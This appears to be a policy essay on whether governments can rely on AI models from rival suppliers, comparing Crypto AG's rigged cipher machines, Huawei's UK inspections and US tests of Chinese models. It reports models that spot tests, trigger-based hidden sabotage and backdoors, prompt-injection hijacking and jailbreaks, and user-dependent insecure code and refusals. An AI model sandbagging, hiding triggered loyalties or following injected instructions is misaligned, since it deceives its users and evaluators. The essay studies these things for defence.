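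Järviniemi and colleagues met the same difficulty when they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. AISI cannot tell whether the newer Anthropic models behave better or just recognise the test, because they suspected a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The test may also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real.

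Both calculations are less reliable for a receiving state if the model can recognize tests. The 0.1% bound may hold only for questions that the model takes to be tests. A compromised system that recognizes the tests will pass far more often than 20% of the time, so the remaining suspicion rises back towards 9.9%.

More realistic tests help somewhat. Souly and colleagues rebuilt ordinary programming tasks from the institute's records of using Claude, and the models could barely distinguish the copies from the originals (the best was right 62% of the time). The models were much better at recognising scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, because the subject was a clue. Souly and colleagues reply that a real task of that sort would look equally suspicious to the model, so the test could still be representative. This is a good reply if nobody has interfered with the model.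 But a supplier who wants to distinguish the real treaty from the imaginary ones can plant a signal, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss sabotage that waits for a trigger.

Because the receiving state has the weights, it could also retrain the model to be less sensitive to such cues. Santos-Grueiro tried this on open-weight models and reduced the planted failures without measurably reducing usefulness. But in the experiments with backdoors, the cue often remained detectable in the model's internal activity after the bad behaviour had stopped, and he does not guarantee that the method removes it.

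### Doctors, aspirin and computer simulations

There is a serious case for relying on a good record anyway. We constantly depend on things we cannot explain, and several philosophers argue that people are right to do so.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from computer simulations. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. Most scientific computing is opaque to everyone in this sense because it has too many steps. If belief required checking them all, scientists would have to give up most of what they have learned from simulations. Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that people may justifiably believe a result if a reliable process produced it. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation of the program, robustness analysis, a history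 of success and failure, and expert knowledge. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) extends the argument to medical AI.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, as the philosopher Alex London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019). He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than being able to explain them. A hospital that insisted on explanations might have to choose a less accurate method, and its patients would be worse off.

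The argument applies with some force to the treaty adviser. A minister can't inspect a human adviser's brain, and the adviser's stated reasons may be rationalisations, so the minister relies on a career that might include a few dozen comparable judgements. Officials can give the model 3,000 tests in an afternoon. They can also ask it the same question again with one detail changed, which no human adviser could answer afresh. If a track record is enough to trust the human, demanding an explanation from the machine looks like prejudice.

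But the officials, unlike Kant's neighbours, have to consider that someone may have arranged the record. A century of success with aspirin would not reassure anyone about a bottle that an enemy had filled. A minister can rely on more than a human adviser's record, because the minister's own government has vetted the adviser and can prosecute a traitor. Few governments would let a rival's intelligence service choose their adviser, however good the candidate's record.

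The four sources of evidence are not equally reliable when the supplier is hostile. The history of success is the weakest, since an enemy in Sobel's game deliberately builds one. The supplier's own validation is no better, though the state can repeat the tests itself. Robustness analysis, which includes checking whether different models agree, is harder to corrupt because the supplier does not control its competitors' models. Agreement is still imperfect evidence, since American and Chinese models leaned the same way on the use of force. Expert knowledge helps where the experts could recognise a bad answer without the model.

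A reliabilist can accept all this, because a system that fails when its supplier chooses is not reliable for treaty advice, whatever its average score. Reliabilism therefore doesn't justify relying on it. London and Durán make a persuasive case that a state need not understand how a model works before using it. But the state still needs evidence that the model is reliable on questions where the supplier would gain from a failure, and a record of good advice on other questions doesn't provide it.

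For routine work such as transcription, a record can be enough, because the cases are numerous and the supplier usually gains little from any one error. The state can also limit its losses by keeping the stakes low. In the two-question game, the enemy waits to lie only because the second question is worth ten times as much as the first. If both were worth 1 point, it would do best to lie at once, and the state would lose one point before it stopped listening. A government is in roughly that position if it gives a rival's model a thousand small tasks, keeps the treaty for its own analysts, and notices when an answer is wrong.

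## Crypto AG cipher machines and Huawei network equipment

Governments relied on equipment from doubtful suppliers long before AI. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly owned the company and weakened its machines so that they could read the messages too. Most customers could check only whether a message enciphered at an embassy came out correctly at the ministry, and the machines had a good record on that test.

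Miller worked mainly from two internal histories, one by the CIA and one by the BND, and officials in both countries did not dispute that they were genuine. The people behind the operation had every reason to present it as a triumph, so their stories of gullible customers deserve some caution. Interviews with former Crypto engineers support the technical part of the account.

### A weakness designed to pass tests

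An electronic cipher machine typically generates a long stream of characters that looks random and adds it to the message, one character at a time. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the machine adds a message letter of 3 to a stream letter of 10 and sends 13. The recipient's machine has the same secret key, so it generates the same stream and subtracts it to recover the message.

In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, saw that a designer could make the stream look endless even though it repeated at short intervals. Suppose it repeats every 5,000 characters. An eavesdropper who subtracts character 5,001 of the transmission from character 1 cancels the stream and is left with the difference between two letters of the original message. Language is predictable enough that codebreakers can often work out both passages from a long run of these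 differences. A customer who only counted how often each character appeared would have found nothing wrong.

*For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's syndicated text of Miller's investigation, dates the first Crypto AG machine with NSA-designed inner workings to 1967. The CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million in 1970, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names. The two agencies later agreed that a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that its weakness, if found, had to be possible to mistake for an ordinary error.

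Customers owned their Crypto AG machines and ran them in their own buildings, but this did not protect them. The NSA intercepted the enciphered messages in transit and broke them, sometimes in seconds instead of months. Because the machines did not secretly send out their keys, a check for unauthorised traffic would not have revealed the weakness. Such a check, like the one the French Treasury made on Qwen, would also not detect a slanted recommendation from an AI treaty adviser.

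### What the customers suspected

The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto of ties to the West, so they never bought from it. That suspicion protected them better than most customers' suspicions did, though they hadn't tested anything. Even so, the CIA history suggests that American spies learned a good deal about both countries by reading other governments' messages about dealing with them.

After Syria complained about its machines, a Crypto engineer, Peter Frutiger, made several trips to Damascus and apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. In 1977 the NSA complained that Syrian diplomatic messages had suddenly become unreadable, and Crypto's chief executive, who knew the secret, fired Frutiger.

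Two Crypto AG engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, went through the internal operations of one cipher machine model step by step. According to the Daily Herald, they became convinced they could break the cipher by comparing only 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. A customer with equally good cryptographers could have tried the same analysis, since it had the machine and both the original and enciphered versions of its messages.

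Even these engineers did not discover who wanted the machines to be weak. When the chief executive told a few of them that Crypto was not entirely free to do what it wanted, they assumed the German government was restricting the technology, which was half right. They had found the weakness by examining the machine, but they could not have learned that way that the CIA owned half the company.

Caflisch once designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. Crypto built fifty machines with the algorithm before executives noticed. The company sold those to banks and put the rigged algorithm back in the rest. Crypto also deliberately made secure versions for friendly governments, so a government that examined a friend's machine might have learned nothing about the security of its own.

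### How the firm reassured them

In 1979 the two agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Stockholm mathematics professor, as Crypto's scientific adviser. He helped design weaknesses that were harder to detect, and his reputation discouraged questions from engineers and customers. When Argentina concluded in 1982 that its Crypto equipment had helped Britain in the Falklands War, Widman flew to Buenos Aires. He said the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler, but that the main product Argentina used was still unbreakable. Argentina accepted this assurance from the supplier's own expert and, according to the CIA history, "swallowed hard, but kept buying."

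Iran had stronger grounds for suspicion. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. Iranian officials questioned Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman, that year and arrested him in 1992. They held him for nine months, until Crypto paid $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. Buehler did not know the secret. At least half a dozen governments, including Argentina's, suspended or cancelled contracts in the scandal that followed, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

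Staying with Crypto looks foolish in hindsight, but a new supplier might not have been safer. The Daily Herald also reports that the CIA used money from Crypto to secretly buy a second encryption company and to prop up a third. A government that compared machines from two competing firms might have been comparing two CIA products. Likewise, agreement between rival AI models is reassuring only if their suppliers are really independent.

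Governments still question suppliers directly, as China did when it asked Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. Argentina's experience with Crypto AG suggests that a supplier's confident answer provides little assurance if the government can't check it.

### Britain's inspectors

Britain arranged to inspect equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that was a major supplier to British telephone and broadband networks. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, which it owned and paid for. The centre's staff, who numbered about 40 in later years, needed the level of security clearance that Britain's intelligence services require. They examined Huawei's products, including the source code (the human-readable text that programmers write), and reported their findings to network operators and the government.

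In 2013 the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee objected to what it called a "self-policing arrangement" at Huawei's cyber security unit, as Information Age reported in *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The committee wanted the unit staffed by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or at least overseen more closely. The National Security Adviser examined these concerns in a review, published as the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). An oversight board followed in 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

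The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and found only minor problems. The NCSC, which reviewed the technical work, repeatedly called the staff world-class. Britain therefore had much of what a receiving state might hope for: capable inspectors it had vetted, years to do the work, and a cooperative supplier.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had given assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, and the board's 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, reached the same conclusion. But the board's *Annual Report 2018* offered only limited assurance.

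### The code they read and the code in use

One reason was that the inspectors could not show that the source code they had read matched the software in use. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. If inspectors compile the source themselves and get a binary equivalent to the one in the network, they know they have read the right code. The board called this binary equivalence.

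The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features British operators had bought. The omission may have been innocent, but staff in Banbury could not assess code they had not received. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The board's 2017 report had already described the partial deliveries but still called the risks sufficiently mitigated.

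The inspectors had the full code, but they found that Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same product twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists several causes, including build machines that contained leftovers from earlier builds and some outdated compilers that could produce different results from the same source. If the centre's binary differed from Huawei's, the cause might be a harmless compiler quirk or added code, and the inspectors would have had to trace each difference to find out.

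By the 2018 report, Huawei and the centre had got one product to build repeatably, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other equipment. The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, but each match took special effort outside Huawei's normal process, and the NCSC doubted that this progress would last.

The inspectors could not confirm that the code they reviewed matched the code running in the network. A flaw they found was probably in the network too, so operators had reason to act on it. But finding no backdoor proved little, because anyone who wanted to hide one would have left it out of the copy sent to Banbury. Even a perfect match would show only that the inspectors had the right code, and they would still have to find anything wrong with it.

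### Poor engineering or sabotage

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release contained six copies, but still included code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating to 2006.

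One of the HCSEC Oversight Board's examples is hard to explain by carelessness alone. If a program copies more data than the destination in memory can hold, it overwrites whatever is next to it, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. Huawei's rules required safe copying functions, which are given the size of the destination and are meant to stop when it is full. The inspectors found lines that redefined a function with a safe name so that it discarded the size and called an unsafe function. Anyone reading the rest of the code would have seen the safe name and probably moved on. The board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

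Hiding bad practice from colleagues is still very different from spying for China, and the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It was probably right, because the faults were basic and widespread, and many attackers could have exploited them. A state planting a backdoor would normally want one that its rivals could not use.

Crypto's secret owners, however, wanted the weaknesses they built into its machines to look like human error, and several hundred real errors would make a deliberate one hard to spot. The NCSC's judgement concerned only the faults that inspectors had found, so it could not rule out a deliberate one that they had missed.

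A careless supplier will try to fix a reported flaw, but a hostile one may replace it with another. In 2019 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but its patch added a command that switched off a layer of protective checks. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed poor processes. That is the likelier explanation, but the patch alone cannot rule out a deliberate weakness like those in Crypto AG's machines.

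### Huawei's answers

Huawei said it was grateful for the 2018 findings and committed to addressing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues*. It later accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve it. The board welcomed the promise but noted that Huawei had not yet said how it would spend the money.

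Huawei said in a public letter, quoted by ISPreview, that it had never used British equipment or information to help other countries gather intelligence, and never would. A company would say this whether or not it was true. Crypto's chief executive went on Swiss television in 1994 to deny charges he knew were true.

Huawei's repairs are better evidence, at least of its willingness to cooperate. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that the company had effectively fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020. Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. Yet the Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year, so the company was fixing the faults that inspectors found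 without becoming much better at avoiding new ones.

### Why Britain ordered the equipment out

In January 2020 Britain decided to limit Huawei's role in its networks but not to exclude it. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, said, "We've never 'trusted' Huawei" (Express & Star, *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say*, 2020). In Baier's terms, Britain was relying on Huawei without trusting it. The NCSC also worried that without intervention Britain could become dependent on the company within three years.

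The policy lasted less than six months. *The Security of 5G* (2020), a report by the House of Commons Defence Committee, records that in July the government banned purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment starting in 2021 and ordered its removal from 5G networks by 2027.

Between the two decisions, the United States had tightened its sanctions. Huawei designed many of its own processors, but its manufacturers made them with American technology and, under the new rule, could not supply them without a licence. The NCSC expected Huawei either to redesign its products around other companies' chips or to try to build new chips with tools free of American technology. If it built new chips, the centre would have to examine unfamiliar tools as well as the products made with them, and the NCSC warned that gaining confidence in the results might be impossible. The sanctions also appeared to stop Huawei from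 sending affected products to Banbury. Moving the centre into a separate company that November allowed it to keep working.

The published case for removing Huawei equipment therefore rested mainly on a forecast that inspection would stop working. The NCSC based that forecast partly on past inspections, citing Huawei's engineering record as a reason to doubt it could manage a redesign safely. But the NCSC did not claim to have found a backdoor, and the oversight board had no input into the decision. Ministers may also have had diplomatic reasons that a technical paper would leave out.

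The NCSC also advised against removing all of Huawei's equipment quickly, arguing that replacing so much of the country's networks in a hurry would be far more dangerous than leaving the equipment in place. It wanted Britain to keep buying Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for a while because there was only one other established supplier. Britain had inspected Huawei's equipment for a decade, but by 2020 its ability to act on what it had learned depended on whether it could buy from someone else.

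### What carries over to AI

A state that downloads an open-weight model avoids much of the problem of binary equivalence. Its experts can examine the same file that its officials use, and they can confirm the match in moments by comparing digital fingerprints. If the supplier runs the model, however, the state must establish that the model it tested is the one in use.

This problem also arises if the state wants to know how the weights were produced. The weights are more like Huawei's binaries than its source code, and the closest equivalent to source code is the training data and the training programs. If the supplier of the treaty adviser handed these over, the state could repeat the training to confirm that they produced the weights, but this would be very expensive for a large model and might not reproduce the weights exactly. If the supplier had left out a few thousand documents, as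 Huawei left out part of its code, the state might never notice.

The larger difference is that people write source code to be read, naming functions and dividing programs into parts with separate tasks. The inspectors in Banbury could find the line that made a safe function unsafe, explain what was wrong with it and tell Huawei to change it. They could also check the code against written coding rules. A model's weights offer nothing comparable, so an inspector who suspects that the treaty adviser favours its supplier cannot point to a line for the supplier to correct.

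Britain spent a decade reading Huawei's code and still gained only limited assurance, so a state should not expect more from examining an AI system's weights. It will have to depend more on experiments, but a supplier can prepare for those, as Crypto AG's owners prepared for statistical tests.

British operators also arranged their networks so that outsiders could not easily reach the vulnerable equipment. A ministry can partly copy this defence by isolating a model from its other systems. This limits what the model can do directly, but it can still influence officials through the advice they ask it for.

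In one respect, the holder of an open-weight model is better off than Crypto's customers or the British inspectors were. Crypto could sell a secure machine to one government and a rigged one to another. Huawei supplied five different versions of its 5G base station software to four British operators, and the NCSC had no evidence that other countries used the same versions, so it could not benefit from foreign inspections. Everyone who downloads the same release of an open-weight model gets the same file, so if a laboratory in one country finds a fault, every other government's copy has it too. A supplier that wanted to mislead only one government would have to plant behaviour in the public file that appears only when that government uses the model.

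## American tests of Chinese open-weight models

The United States already tests Chinese AI models on copies it holds. Most of the published work comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. CAISI is also responsible for assessing the security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using them.

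### Running a rival's model on American servers

In the summer of 2026 the centre examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service.

A company can add filters to its online service that are not part of the model's weights, and CAISI warns that tests of the online versions might give different results, especially on security. A ministry should therefore test whichever version its officials will use.

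Even with all of GLM-5.2's weights, the centre needed instructions from the supplier, Z.ai, to measure the model fairly. The model comes in a full version and a compressed one, and the centre ran the compressed one because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. Staff then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to confirm that they had configured the model correctly. For the mathematics tests they used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

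### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 public and private benchmarks.

Some tests measured how often AI agents could be hijacked. An agent that handles office work has to read emails and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. The agent is hijacked if it follows those instructions instead of its user's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents ran malware and passed on their users' login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST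 Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in one set of tests V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

A ministry that lets a model read its incoming mail should take the risk of hijacking seriously, but that risk has little to do with loyalty. An easily hijacked model will follow instructions hidden in an email by anyone, including the supplier's enemies.

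The centre also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Again, this matters to a government worried about what criminals could do with the model, but the officials with the treaty adviser aren't asking it to help with a crime.

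CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, iHLS reports. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

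A well-informed official can recognise the slant of a model that repeats the party line on a public dispute, because the party publishes its line. A treaty adviser with a hidden loyalty could avoid every official slogan, get a perfect score on these 190 questions, and still leave out the spare missiles.

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* objects that NIST's evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. That is a fair reply to anyone who took the results as proof of sabotage. But NIST's published findings do not come from a search for backdoors, so they don't rule out backdoors either.

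### Kimi, GLM and a newer DeepSeek

In CAISI's next evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. A Spanish ministry that tested the model only in Spanish would have found almost no agreement with the talking points. The treaty officials should put each question to their adviser in both sides' languages and compare the answers.

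CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 covered only ability and cost. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which DeepSeek could hardly have prepared for. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes the wider conclusion that China is losing ground, because an independent index shows a roughly constant gap. The difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's is still a good reason to keep some tests secret from suppliers.

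GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek models on security. The centre hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them hijacked the model. An automated attacker that refined its attempts needed more effort to hijack GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models, though the closed American models required even more. The susceptibility to hijacking seen in 2025 was evidently a fault of particular models, so a government that had treated it as a permanent feature of Chinese AI would have been wrong within a year.

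GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on software. Refusals offer limited protection in any open-weight model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their results four days before the company was due to release the weights, and Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a selection of hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. A second government's participation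 makes the results more credible, but the tests measured how useful Kimi K3 would be to a hacker, not whether a state could trust it.

### What the government tests covered

| Evaluation | Subjects tested | Nearest approach to hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (NIST) | Ability, cost, adoption, hijacking, harmful requests, political narratives | Agreement with official Chinese narratives |
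| Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI) | Ability, adoption, censorship in four languages | Agreement with official Chinese narratives |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | Ability, cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Ability, hijacking, harmful requests | None |
| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) | Hacking ability, safeguards against hacking | None |

CAISI has mostly tried to find out how close Chinese developers are to American ones and what an attacker could do with the Chinese models. These are sensible priorities for a government that expects to defend itself against the models. But none of the five evaluations tested the models' advice, so they don't show whether it favours the supplier, which a government would need to know if it wanted to use that advice. The closest American work on this is the CFPD benchmark of foreign policy decisions, and CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* urges national security organisations to continue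 this kind of testing.

CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2, but the tests it lists are all black-box tests, which would have worked equally well through a sealed interface. Holding the copy mainly gave the centre privacy and a fixed version to test. It has published no findings from inside the model that could point to a concealed aim.

The government may know more than it publishes. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party received classified briefings for their joint report on Chinese models, and the report has a classified annex. Public testing, however, is under pressure to be fast. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守*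 (2026). Three days is enough to run a prepared set of hijacking and jailbreaking tests, but it leaves very little time to search for something the supplier has hidden.

### Changing who the user appears to be

Researchers can look for behaviour aimed at one government by giving a model the same task many times and changing only what they tell it about the user. Two American companies have tested Chinese models this way on coding tasks, which are easier to grade than advice.

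*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike wrote 121 versions of the instructions. They began by telling the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the answers. A second AI model graded the security of the code and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

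When the instructions gave no information about the user, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When they specified that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is an increase of about 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%, and it amounts to about 20 more vulnerable answers out of 250. With so many versions to compare, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance. But chance gaps would not cluster around particular subjects, and CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code after mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

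In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a program to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt did not mention a client. When the prompt named a financial institution in Tibet as the client, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled customers' data unsafely and produced invalid code. Its response still described the program as following "PayPal's best practices".

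R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost never did. In its written reasoning, it would plan the program in detail, sometimes adding that the group was sensitive but that it should focus on the technical question. It then replied that it couldn't help, though an official who had read only the reasoning would have expected it to write the program.

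Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the *Washington Post* that before this study people had worried about such behaviour "largely without evidence", according to Tom's Hardware.

CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Llama is American, so a model's country of origin is an unreliable guide to what it has since learned. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that a company can download a Chinese model, adapt it and build it into a product under a new name. A ministry that wants to avoid this pattern would have to ask what its "American" or "French" model was trained on.

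### Booz Allen's five coding models

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does a lot of work for the American government, ran a similar study in May 2026. It tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, each model had to build a system for administrators to manage user accounts, both with and without being told that the customer was a US government agency. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports how much each model's vulnerability score changed, and how often each model refused mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in Beijing.

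| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Qwen's result is alarming if it holds up, but it is weak evidence about Chinese models in general, because DeepSeek's score barely changed and Kimi's did not change at all. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's, so an agency that cared only about secure code would have chosen a Chinese model. Booz Allen acknowledges that Kimi "performed best overall", yet recommends that the government ban all four Chinese models.

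Claude's behaviour also depended on the user. Its code became more secure when the customer was an American agency. Booz Allen also ran the tasks with a Chinese government agency as the customer, but published no vulnerability scores for that version. Those scores would have helped show whether Claude writes safer code for any government or only for the American one.

Booz Allen included a good control in its refusal tests by pairing each task involving China with a matching one about Russia, such as a tool to detect Russian state hackers instead of Chinese ones. A model that refused both might be refusing military work in general, but one that refused only the China version was protecting Chinese interests, whatever the reason. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* states that every Chinese developer's model refused the China version and completed the Russia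 version in all cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 8% refusal rate for DeepSeek in the same document. In a webinar, the researchers said "every time or almost every time". The selective pattern may well be real, but the appendix overstates it.

When a model openly refuses, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. In one test, MiniMax's written reasoning quoted a rule against helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the missile-telemetry code. The code used six software packages that it had no valid way to load, and it had more bugs than the model's usual work.

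### Objections to the coding tests

Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. This could distort the comparison. If a model refuses the most sensitive requests made in one user's name but answers every request made in another's, the graded programs for the two users come from different mixes of tasks.

Some of the longer descriptions of the user also changed more than the user's identity. The American defence contractor demanded hardened code that would pass a rigorous security review, while the neutral user did not mention security. A model might write better code for the contractor just because of that demand. Booz Allen also included a fairer pair, in which engineers at a Chinese and an American telephone company gave almost identical instructions. The headline figures come from a simpler comparison that added only a phrase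 about a federal agency.

It is also unclear how Booz Allen accessed the Chinese models. Its report lists both online and locally hosted models, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. If so, some of the bias could have come from the companies' online services rather than the weights. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that Chinese models may be more prone to bias when people use them online. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by testing the raw weights.

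Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, objected that the prompts were unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to announce that he works for the FBI. He also thought the published evidence was too weak to establish a cause or to support conclusions about Chinese models as a class. The table supports his second point, but Heim has a good answer to the first. An AI agent that works on existing software reads the files around it, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the agency that owns it, so the agent can see the agency's name without the user mentioning it.

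A ministry could strip such names from files before giving them to a coding model. It could not do this for the treaty adviser, because a treaty names the parties and the adviser needs to know whose forces it is supposed to protect. Officials could still use the same method by asking for advice on one draft while posing as American, Chinese or Brazilian officials. They would have trouble scoring the answers, because a hard-coded password is a flaw in anyone's software, but different countries have good reasons to want different advice.

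### The interests of the testers

The testers have interests of their own and may find some results easier to publish than others. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) discusses the centre's work on DeepSeek as a way to help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The letter also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined in the testing unit.

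Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and calls for more of it in its report, and CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software. A Booz Allen press release (2026) said that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which sounds like deliberate concealment, but the company's report contains no such finding.

The companies behind the four Chinese models did not respond when Fox News asked about the Booz Allen study. The Chinese editors who introduced the translated think-tank report on Huxiu argued that the "security threats" in American warnings of this kind ultimately serve to lobby the American government into suppressing China. Some of the warnings do come with commercial demands. The House Homeland Security Committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

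The testers' interest in the results is a reason to check their work, but several results went against that interest. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but found in 2026 that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack, and Booz Allen published a good score for Kimi.

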